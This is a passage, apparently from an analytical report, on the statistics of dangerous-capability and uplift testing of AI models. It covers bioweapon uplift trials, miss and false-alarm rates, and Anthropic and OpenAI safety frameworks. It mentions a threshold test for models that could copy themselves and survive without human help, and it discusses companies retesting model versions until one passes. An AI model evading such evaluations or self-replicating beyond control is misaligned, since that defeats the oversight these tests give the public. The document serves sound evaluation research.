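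Hochberg's procedure, another of the eleven methods in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, extends the idea to individual capabilities. It clears all three if the largest p-value is at most 5%, as the intersection-union rule would. If not, it clears the two with the smaller p-values if the second largest is at most 2.5%. If that fails too, it clears only the one with the smallest p-value, provided that value is at most 1.7%. With p-values of 2%, 3% and 20%, it would clear none. Unlike Bonferroni, Simes and Hochberg both need assumptions about how the tests are related.

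### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

The clearest dispute over these corrections began in January 2024, when OpenAI published an uplift trial of GPT-4, then its leading model. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the trial as the largest human evaluation up to that time of AI's effect on biological risk information.

The trial had 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half the experts and half the students the internet alone, and the rest the internet and GPT-4, making four groups of 25. The experts who got GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse to answer dangerous questions.

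Everyone had up to five hours to complete five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. OpenAI measured accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how difficult participants found the tasks. On the two measures where GPT-4 seemed to help, the average gains were:

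| Average gain with GPT-4, out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI ran one-sided tests for each measure, task and group, and applied the Bonferroni correction. None of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", though it wrote that access might help experts find information about biological threats. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure, and so had not needed the correction.

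OpenAI did not state the number of tests or the corrected significance level. Five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 tests, each at a level of 0.1%. With 25 people in each group, a test that had 80% power before the correction would miss a real effect about three-quarters of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects, and that in tests of model risk, misses may be much worse than false alarms.

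Recruiting more people would have reduced the error rates, but OpenAI had kept the number down partly because every participant learns something about making biological threats. Enlarging this kind of trial therefore adds to the risk it is meant to measure.

Press reports emphasised the reassuring interpretation. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, called the result "good news, sort of". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought the result should worry people. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for studies in which researchers try many comparisons and report whichever one is significant, whereas OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. The simplest test of that question gave a significant result.

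Marcus also looked at how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached this level with GPT-4 than without it. He compared this to flipping five coins and getting all tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. On the formulation task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the level, compared with 1 of the 25 without it.

These last two arguments are weaker than they look. The same experts did all five tasks, so the five results are not independent. If the group with GPT-4 happened to include better biologists, it would tend to lead on every task. Marcus also singled out the experts after seeing that they had benefited more than the students. On the formulation task, if GPT-4 made no difference, five successes would split at least that unevenly in favour of the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

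His main objection is stronger. OpenAI wanted a "tripwire" to warn of danger, and a correction that makes warnings rarer suits that purpose poorly. But the significant result for total accuracy would be more convincing if OpenAI had named accuracy as the main measure beforehand. Of the five measures scored, accuracy also showed the largest gain for experts, so readers can't tell whether another measure would have become the "obvious" one if it had gained the most. Marcus asked for a larger trial of experts with a single test registered in advance, which would have dealt with both problems.

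Even that trial would not have shown whether the gain was dangerous. OpenAI did not know how large an increase in accuracy would matter, so nobody could say whether the data ruled out a dangerous increase. A tester who presumed danger would have had to choose the size of increase that mattered first.

We can learn little about current models from the result. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk classification for biology. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which worked with OpenAI on follow-up research, pointed out that the earlier experiments had covered only written tasks. Later trials have also had participants work in laboratories.

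### Testing one model after another

Suppose a company tests ten dangerous models over several years, with a 5% miss rate each time. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one model passes is 40%. The same is true of ten companies with one dangerous model each. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.5% per model.

Companies often reuse their tests, so the misses may not be independent. If one blind spot caused every miss, the chance of any miss would stay at 5%, but all ten models would pass when a miss occurred. The average number of missed models is half a model whether the misses are independent or share a cause. The shared blind spot is probably worse if several dangerous models on the market would do more harm than one.

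A company can also create this problem with a single model. If it keeps making small changes to a dangerous model and retesting until a version passes, it has a 40% chance of getting a pass within ten independent tries, even if no version is any safer. To report its miss rate accurately, the company therefore has to count the versions that failed.

Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han studied how well a set of tests keeps up with improving models in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and assume that an AI system becomes more dangerous over time. Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which depends on how well the tests cover it, and the estimate of a system's danger is the highest level that any test detects. The chance of failing to notice that the system has crossed a threshold is

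e^(−A)

where A is the detection rate added up over every level from the threshold to the system's true level.

Suppose the threshold is 5, the system reaches 10, and the detection rate is 0.5 throughout. Then A is 2.5, and the chance of missing the crossing is about 8%. If the detection rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, A is only 0.9 and the chance rises to 41%. If the threshold is also above level 6, the chance can exceed 80%. So a company that raises its capability threshold may also become more likely to miss a crossing, unless it builds harder tests at the same time.

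Better tests also detect the crossing sooner. If danger rises by one level per time step, quadrupling the detection rate cuts the average delay from about 1.5 steps to 0.5, counting only the crossings that the tests detect. The paper recommends dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests of more severe dangers. A sudden jump is easy to miss if all the tests are near the current level, and testing only at the threshold gives little warning that models are approaching it.

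The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and his colleagues acknowledge that real detection rates would be hard to estimate from published tests. They also assume that false positives never happen, so in their model adding tests can only help. With real tests, the highest of many results would often overstate the danger, because each test adds another chance of error. Ten tests at the 5% level, for example, have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

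### Combining the results

A company with several test results needs a rule for combining them into one verdict. The table below compares rules applied to five independent tests of the same capability, each of which misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

| Raise the alarm if | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any test flags the model | 0.03% | 23% |
| At least 2 do | 0.7% | 2% |
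| At least 3 do | 6% | 0.1% |
| All 5 do | 67% | Almost none |

Requiring two flags gives fewer errors of both kinds than a single test, so a company that insists on either one flag or all five may be missing an easy improvement. The benefit shrinks if the five tests share a weakness, such as poor elicitation, because they will then tend to miss the same models.

The rule should also fit what the tests measure. If they cover different capabilities, a flag on any of them matters, because a model that can help with viruses is no safer for being weak in chemistry. If they cover steps that an attacker must all complete, a clear failure on one step could be reassuring even when the model does well on the rest, provided the attacker can't get past that step another way, such as by hiring someone.

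Many companies make an overall judgment instead of applying a fixed rule. Claude Opus 4 had mixed scores, which would have raised the alarm under a rule that any one test is enough, but not under a rule that all tests must agree. Anthropic weighed the results together. AISI's template for arguing that a system lacks a dangerous ability also combines several evaluations. Experts making an overall judgment can give less weight to a badly graded test, which a fixed rule can't do. But the error rate of their judgment is unknown unless someone measures it. A company could do this by mixing results from models known to be dangerous into the files its reviewers assess, without telling them which ones they are.

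### Fixing the analysis in advance

These error rates hold only if the company chose its rule before seeing the results. EMEA wanted drug companies to name their correction in advance because different valid methods can lead to different conclusions. In its guidance, the FDA asks researchers to explain any departure from the plan and to report unplanned analyses separately. For a capability test, the plan should state which claim the company presumes true, which tests count, how it will combine them, and how many versions it may retest.

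When the plan doesn't cover a situation, EMEA's fallback is a conservative method such as Bonferroni, which makes it harder to conclude that a drug works. A company that presumed its model safe and used the same fallback would make alarms less likely. A cautious company would have to choose its fallback based on which error it fears more.

Bova and his colleagues suggest that testers also write down what results they would expect if their current estimate of the danger were right, and if it were too low. They worry that companies facing a deadline will dismiss early warnings as false positives and then run new tests to justify the dismissal. Predictions made beforehand would make this harder to do unnoticed.

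A plan should not make people ignore a danger they didn't think to test for. If a model unexpectedly completes a hazardous task during an unrelated exercise, the company should investigate. It could let unplanned findings raise an alarm but never cancel one. This would push the false alarm rate above the one stated in the plan, so the company should account for the extra alarms when it sets that rate.

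## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

A model can outscore experts on a virology quiz and still be of little use to a novice who doesn't know what to ask it. Uplift trials, such as OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, directly test how much a model helps people. But testing people is slow and expensive, so most of these trials are small, which makes it easy to miss a dangerous effect.

### How an uplift trial works

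Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about and randomly assign each to one of two groups. The control group has ordinary internet access, and the other group also has an AI model, preferably without its safeguards. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI might also be better at biology. Everyone attempts the same task, such as growing cells or writing a plan, and graders who don't know who had the model score the results.

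Researchers can report the effect as a ratio or as a difference. If 5% of the control group and 10% of the AI group succeed, the *risk ratio* is 2 and the difference is 5 percentage points. A rise from 0.01% to 0.02% also gives a risk ratio of 2 but means far fewer extra successes, so publishing both figures is useful.

The result also depends on what the control group can use. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker, so its results show how much AI has added to the danger since then. A company that let its control group use competitors' current models would instead measure how much one more release adds, and would probably find less uplift.

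### Why a small trial can miss a large effect

Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and the researchers want to detect a doubling to 10%. They use a two-sided 5% significance level, which allows for an effect in either direction, and want 80% power. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. Here the answer is about 430 people in each group.

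| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 5% | 25% | 50 |

The main problem is that trials need far more people when success is rare. Detecting a doubling of the success rate takes about 80 people in each group if a fifth of the control group succeed, but thousands if only 1 in 100 do. Dangerous tasks tend to be hard for novices, so the trials that best represent the threat also tend to need the most people.

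With 75 people in each group, a trial would miss a doubling from 5% to 10% about four times in five. The researchers would then correctly report "no significant difference", and many readers would take this to mean that the model made no dangerous difference.

### Testing against a largest tolerable effect

Medical researchers have a standard way to avoid this mistake. To show that a gentler drug works nearly as well as the usual one, they run a *non-inferiority test*, which asks whether the new drug could be worse by more than a stated margin. In an uplift trial, the margin would be the largest increase in success that the company is willing to tolerate:

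1. Before the trial, state the largest tolerable increase.
2. After the trial, calculate a 95% confidence interval for the increase.
3. Clear the model only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

Under this rule, the company assumes the model is dangerous unless the trial shows otherwise, so an uninformative trial no longer clears it. If the true effect is at or above the margin, the company will wrongly clear the model at most about 2.5% of the time.

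This test also needs many participants. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI, the company would tolerate a rise of up to 5 percentage points, and the AI makes no difference. The trial then needs about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of clearing the model. If the AI instead raises success to 7%, still within the tolerated rise, the trial needs about 980 people in each group, because the true effect is closer to the limit.

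The company has to use judgment to set the margin, because statistics can't supply it. A rise of 5 percentage points means one extra success every two years if ten people a year would seriously attempt the task, but 50 a year if a thousand would. The company also has to judge how bad each success would be, how likely other obstacles are to stop the attacker, and how much good the model would do for everyone else.

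### The eight-week laboratory trial

The largest public test of AI help with laboratory work is the 153-person trial mentioned at the start. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes Anthropic's 2024 pilot with eight people, which found no uplift, partly because even those without AI did surprisingly well on basic tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports another pilot, which compared access to OpenAI's o1 model and the internet with access to the internet alone. It was also too small to give significant results.

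*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger trial, which Anthropic helped to sponsor through the Frontier Model Forum. Novices, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory near Boston for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave 77 of them internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received laboratory instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

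The main outcome was completing three tasks that model the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI helps, so they did not set a largest tolerable effect. A rough calculation from the same counts gives an interval of −10 to +7 percentage points for the difference, which readers can still compare with the largest effect they would tolerate.

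| Largest tolerable effect | Does the trial rule out anything larger? |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times the success rate | No |
| 2 times | No |
| 2.8 times | Yes, narrowly |
| 5 times | Yes |
| 5 percentage points more | No |
| 10 percentage points more | Yes |

The last two multiples are the cutoffs Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4's planning trial. By that standard, the laboratory result is reassuring about mid-2025 models, although a multiple of the completion rate differs from a multiple of the average score on a written plan. The result is less reassuring to someone who thinks a doubling would be dangerous.

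It would help companies to know how much real-world risk a given ratio implies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These are guesses, but as a starting point, a company that would not accept a doubled risk of an outbreak should set its margin well below five.

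The trial had less power than its designers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given 90% power. Using the rate they observed in the internet group, they calculated that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. It would therefore miss an effect of that size nearly two-thirds of the time, so a null result is weak evidence that no such effect exists.

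### Signs of help in the same data

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% completed the cell task, compared with 55% in the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in completion was statistically significant (p = 2.5%), but it would not be after a Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, but these results are not independent because the same people attempted all the steps.

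To use more of this evidence, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks in the trial, the three core ones plus measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% chance that the true factor is between 0.74 and 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

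Readers can use a probability distribution to apply the earlier rule for weighing misses against false alarms. If this distribution is roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that AI more than doubles success on a typical task, or odds of about 1 to 7. Someone who considers a doubling dangerous should then clear these models only if they judge a miss to be at most about seven times as bad as a false alarm, and few people worried about pandemics would choose a ratio that low.

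Trials using written and computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). These results are compatible with those of the laboratory trial, because knowing the right answer is only part of laboratory work. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to carry out the physical steps.

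Novices may also fail to get the best out of a model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the AI models working alone often beat the novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo, even though the models could have examined pictures of their experiments. This is the elicitation problem again, but here the participants have to do the eliciting. If real attackers practise for longer or are better at using AI, the trial understates the danger. It could also overstate the danger, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire any materials.

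### Trials of written plans

Companies more often ask people to write a plan or a laboratory protocol, which takes days instead of months. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with an uplift trial, although OpenAI had run its GPT-4 trial in 2024.

In the 2025 trial of bioweapon acquisition plans, Anthropic found less uplift from Claude Sonnet 4 than from Opus 4, and every participant made at least one critical mistake. In later trials, people with PhD-level training did a harder task, writing a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained, any one of which was serious enough to ruin the procedure.

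| Model and trial | People with the model / without | Result | Level treated as notable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, acquisition plan (May 2025) | 8–10 in each group | 1.70× | 2.8× or less acceptable, 5× or more dangerous |
| Claude Opus 4, acquisition plan (May 2025) | 8–10 in each group | 2.53× | Same |
| Claude Opus 4.5, virus protocol (November 2025) | 10 / 11 | 1.97×, 5.8 critical failures | Above 2×, or fewer than 4.5 failures |
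| Claude Mythos Preview, virus protocol (April 2026) | 12 / 6 | 4.3 critical failures | Fewer than 1.8 failures |

Opus 4.5's estimated ratio was within 0.03 of the 2× cutoff, which Anthropic had registered in advance. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.5, so we can't tell from the trial which side of the cutoff the true ratio is on. When a company compares only the estimate with a cutoff, a model whose true effect is exactly at the cutoff will pass about half the time.

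The ratio also depends on how well the control group does. An earlier trial of Opus 4 on the virus task gave everyone two days, while the Opus 4.5 trial gave everyone four. The average score with AI rose from 0.498 to 0.668, but the ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97 because the control group also improved. An attacker with months to prepare might be more like the four-day group, but nobody knows how either group would have done after months.

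Between November and April, Anthropic lowered its cutoff for a notable result from 4.5 failures to 1.8. The Mythos Preview group's average of 4.3 would have met the November cutoff but was far above the new one. Anthropic noted that the task has a published solution, and it had already called the November cutoffs highly conservative, since a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. Even so, a group now has to perform much better before its result counts as notable, and the data could not show whether that was the right trade-off.

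Averages may also be the wrong measure if one capable attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe. In a separate trial, Anthropic asked ten PhD-level biologists to plan a catastrophic biological scenario using Mythos Preview. It would have considered even one credible plan notable if the model had substantially improved it. Graders found no such plan, but with only ten participants, the share of similar people who would produce one could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

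Anthropic's trial of Mythos 5 in June 2026 used five teams of three. Anthropic reported that every plan had at least one critical gap and that the non-expert teams described the uplift as moderate to high for most steps. Participants' impressions are weaker evidence than a measured difference from a control group. In another exercise, two-person teams wrote plans with the model in 16 hours. Graders estimated that these plans would have taken 40–95 working days without AI, but no team attempted the task without it. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 later encouraged Anthropic to scale up its human-run evaluations.

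### Amazon's definition of material uplift

Amazon ran a much larger planning trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 527 people with limited scientific training plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some planned with only the internet, some had the AI from the start, and some first wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI the next day. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved AI rated each plan four to six times.

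Gupta and colleagues defined "material" uplift beforehand. At least one measure had to rise by 10% or more of its scale, the rise had to be significant after a Bonferroni correction, and both conditions had to hold for new plans as well as revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this definition. Amazon then added safeguards and reported that the model no longer met it.

Stating an effect size in advance is better than asking only whether AI made any difference. But Amazon required a 10% rise to find material uplift, whereas a non-inferiority test would require evidence ruling out a rise that large before clearing the model. Suppose the estimated rise in some score is 8% of the scale, with an interval from 1% to 15%. Under Amazon's rule, this is not material uplift. A company that presumed danger would conclude that it had not ruled out a 10% rise.

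Amazon's rule can also miss effects larger than its 10% margin. When the true rise is slightly above 10%, the estimate will often fall below it by chance, and requiring the model to reach 10% in two comparisons makes a miss more likely. Allowing any one of several measures to trigger the rule reduces the misses, but correcting for multiple tests adds some back. Amazon could calculate the overall miss rate by simulating the trial with a model that truly raises scores by 10% or 15%.

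### When results arrive after the next model

Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that the results of its wet-lab research "remain ambiguous", especially because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. The eight-week trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it the following February. Participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 near the end of the trial, so the result reflects a mixture of models.

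Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to a senior author writing for METR (2026). Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, including preparation. Adding participants would make a future trial more precise, but recruiting them could delay it.

A finding that a model is dangerous stays useful for longer than a finding that it gives little help. If an old model gave novices dangerous help, a stronger successor probably would too, but the successor to a model that gave little help might still be dangerous. If a company waits for very precise evidence that a model gives little help, few people may still be using that model when the evidence arrives.

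METR proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model. If a trial showed that a model with a certain score on a virology benchmark gave people little help in the laboratory, a new model with a similar score would be less worrying, but one with a much higher score would need a new trial. This works only if the benchmark tracks what people can do with the model, and it may not, because computer tasks differ from laboratory work.

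Cybersecurity testers can partly avoid the delay because a model can carry out many attacks itself. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 without human participants by having it attempt hacking challenges, some in simulated networks. Testers can rerun such challenges for each new model, but they don't measure how much the model would help a human hacker.

While a trial runs, the company still has to decide who can use the model. Suppose restricting a harmless model for a year does 1 unit of harm, leaving a dangerous one unrestricted for a year does 100 units, and there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. Over a six-month trial, the expected harm is 5 units if the company leaves the model unrestricted and 0.45 units if it restricts it. If the chance of danger were only 0.5%, those figures would be 0.25 and about 0.5, so leaving the model unrestricted would be better.

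METR accepts that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten its safeguards later. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can't do this, because people can keep copies and remove the safeguards. METR also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took months to develop.

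## What company safety frameworks specify and leave out

Anthropic and Amazon both set cutoffs in advance for some of their tests. A safety framework could set rules for every model by stating which success rates are dangerous, how sure the company has to be before it clears a model, and what happens when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI have published long descriptions of the capabilities that worry them, but neither company's framework states an acceptable rate of misses or false alarms.

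### The frameworks compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still using it in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* announced a verdict under it. The table compares these two frameworks with Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), whose testing rules date from October 2024. Other developers, including Meta, also have frameworks.

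| | Anthropic 2023 | Anthropic 2025 | Anthropic 2026 | OpenAI 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability threshold** | In words, plus a task score for autonomy | In words, with a few numbers | In words, with a few numbers | In words, with a few numbers |
| **Test cutoff** | For autonomy only | None | None | Set in advance but not stated |
| **Sample size or confidence level** | 10 tries per task, no confidence level | None | None | None |
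| **Tolerated miss rate** | None | None | None | None, but asks for "high recall" |
| **Safety margin** | 6× effective compute | "Sufficiently" far below, no number | None stated | None stated |
| **If the evidence is unclear** | Pause if a test triggers, then investigate | Treat the model as above the threshold | No general rule | Advisers can ask for deeper tests |
| **Who decides** | Board approves changes to the policy | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | CEO or someone the CEO names |

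Most of the numbers in the later frameworks help define capability thresholds. For example, OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement is met if a model makes a generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. This figure specifies how fast is too fast, but not how sure OpenAI would have to be that progress was slower.

### The numerical test of 2023

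Anthropic's first policy had a numerical test for one danger, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic listed five example tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. The model got ten tries at each task, with a budget of about $1,000 per try, and passed the task if it succeeded at least once. A model that passed at least half the tasks met the threshold.

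Anthropic accepted a single success because it expected a model with a 10% success rate to be easy to improve. This is a sensible reason for a low cutoff, but we can't work out the miss rate from it. Suppose a model's tries are independent and all have the same chance of success, whatever the task. With five tasks, the model has to pass three to trigger the alarm.

| True success rate per try | Chance of passing a given task | Chance of triggering the alarm |
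|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

A model with exactly the 10% success rate that concerned Anthropic would fail to set off the alarm 23% of the time. With 20 tasks instead of five, that figure would fall to about 5%. Anthropic had therefore published almost everything readers needed to work out a miss rate, but it had not said which true success rate the test had to catch, or how reliably.

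Anthropic set no cutoff for biological weapons. It wrote that experts disagreed about every layer of the problem, including "what increase in risk is meaningful".

IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* objected to the autonomy test on other grounds. A pass mark of half the tasks is hard to translate into risk to society, so IAPS suggested stating thresholds as absolute risk instead. Its example was a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that could not have happened without AI. This is a limit on harm, and a company would need two more estimates to turn it into a miss rate:

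risk = chance that the model is dangerous × miss rate × chance that a missed model leads to catastrophe

If the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and a missed model has a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe, the company can tolerate a miss rate of 10%. If a missed model has a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, it can tolerate only 1%. Estimates of how likely a missed model is to lead to catastrophe are mostly guesswork, so two companies could adopt the same limit and still test very differently. But each would have to publish its guess to justify its tests, and outsiders could then dispute it.

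### What a sixfold margin covers

The 2023 policy also had a numerical safety margin. Anthropic wanted its tests to trigger early enough that a model would still need six times as much *effective compute* to become dangerous. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved.

The reason for the margin was that models keep improving between tests. Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model could pass one test and grow a great deal before the next. It works like this:

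1. Say that real danger starts at 6 units of effective compute, and the tests trigger at 1 unit.
2. A model at just under 1 unit passes, and training continues.
3. The next test comes at just under 4 units. The alarm goes off while the model is still at two-thirds of the dangerous level.

The gap between tests can use up a factor of four of the 6× buffer, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for everything else that might go wrong, such as weak elicitation. If the true buffer were 3×, the tests would trigger at 2 units. A model could then pass at just under 2 and reach almost 8 before its next test, exceeding the danger point of 6.

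The 6× buffer protected people only if it existed, and Anthropic could not reliably check that it did. In October 2024, the company reported that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions because its techniques could not produce confident ones. The same review found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques and that one round of testing had finished three days late. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

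Anthropic then replaced the 6× figure with informal estimates of how much test results would improve before the next round. The new policy kept the fourfold trigger for full testing but extended the time limit from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, could also set the trigger at a smaller increase for a model just below a threshold.

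### A duty to show that the threshold is far away

The policy of October 2024 was stricter in one important way, although it removed the numbers. In the 2023 tests, a model triggered an alarm if it scored too high. Under the later policy, the company had to make an affirmative case that the model was far enough from each threshold, and if it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

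The case needed four parts. Anthropic had to identify the most likely and most serious threats, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, show that researchers with realistic resources could not draw out those skills, and forecast how much later improvements might change the results. Anthropic expected that for long periods it might be unable to rule out a danger even though the model was not demonstrably close to the threshold, and in those periods it would use the stronger safeguards.

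Anthropic's policy applied the presumption of danger described earlier, but without an error limit. The company had to show that the model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold, which one reader could take to mean a probability below 30% and another below 1%. Under the cost-ratio rule, clearing a model at 30% makes sense only if a miss is at most about twice as bad as a false alarm, while clearing it at 1% makes sense even if a miss is 99 times as bad. Someone who thinks a missed bioweapons capability would be thousands of times worse than an unnecessary filter would reject both readings, and could not tell from the policy which one Anthropic meant.

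The requirement also had an exception. Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible ways of improving a finished model. Some such exception is unavoidable, since nobody can test for techniques that don't exist yet. But if a new prompting method made a cleared model dangerous, the company could call the advance surprising and say its verdict had been correct. Outsiders could judge that claim more easily if the company had written down beforehand how much improvement it expected.

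During this period, Anthropic moved its test cutoffs into the reports it published with each model. For Claude Opus 4, for example, it used cutoffs of 2.8× and 5×. It also planned to describe, where possible, the results that would show a model was no longer safe under the basic safeguards. These reports seem a reasonable place for numbers that change with every model, though a company can revise a cutoff there more quietly than in its main policy.

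### Version 3.4 and the "strong argument"

In version 3.4 of its safety framework, Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for a "strong argument". For known chemical and biological weapons, the argument must show that using or stealing the model will not make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

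In 2025, the company had to show that the model was far from the threshold. Now it has to make a case about what people could do with the model once safeguards are in place. A developer could do this by showing that the model is too weak to help anyone, or that it is capable but its filters are very hard to get around. This is closer to what the public cares about. It also makes a capability test one piece of evidence among several, so a tolerated miss rate for the test alone would no longer be enough, and the company would need a limit for the whole argument.

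Anthropic's policy no longer requires it to act as though a model had passed a threshold, though it can still choose to presume danger, as it did for Mythos 5.1. The company now promises to discuss, in a risk report every three to six months, whether it believes it has crossed each threshold.

Anthropic lists the strong argument among its recommendations for the whole industry, separately from its own plans. The company says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, because if one developer pauses while others race ahead, the least careful companies will set the pace. For known chemical and biological weapons, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, and it expects to meet the recommended standard too. It commits to the strong argument in one situation. If it has a model above the AI research threshold and "clear evidence" that no competitor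 will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The capability thresholds themselves have become more precise. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which it revised in May 2026, concerns a model that can replace the scarce experts now needed to develop them. Anthropic specifies a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, experts who number in the hundreds worldwide, and a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. From this, an evaluator knows quite well which ability to look for, but not how much evidence would be enough to conclude that a model lacks it.

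### How single words set the standard

When a policy has no error rates, ordinary words have to do their work. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best example. A model can meet it by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold also counts as met if all of the following hold:

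1. Anthropic will "observe or expect" AI capabilities to progress twice as fast as they otherwise would have, and also twice as fast as in the fastest extended period before AI contributed much to the research.
2. It is "plausible" that the doubling is substantially due to automated research, rather than to more staff or more computing power.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

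The word "expect" lets the company raise the alarm on a forecast, before the acceleration has happened. If the policy had said only "observe", the alarm would come later, perhaps after the faster research had produced the next model. The word "plausible" also makes misses rarer. Suppose Anthropic saw progress double and put the chance that automation was the main cause at 30%. Most people would call that plausible, so the second condition would hold, but it would fail if the policy said "likely" instead.

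The first condition, by contrast, requires progress to be double both of two baselines, the second of which is the fastest pace over at least three model generations. This reduces false alarms from a single good year, but progress 1.9 times as fast would not meet the condition, even if everyone were certain that AI had caused it.

The same kind of wording appears in other parts of the policy:

| Words in version 3.4 | What they apply to | Error they make rarer |
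|---|---|---|
| "observe or expect" | Whether progress has doubled | Miss |
| "plausible" | Whether automation caused the doubling | Miss |
| "strong argument" | Whether users and thieves can cause much more harm | Miss |
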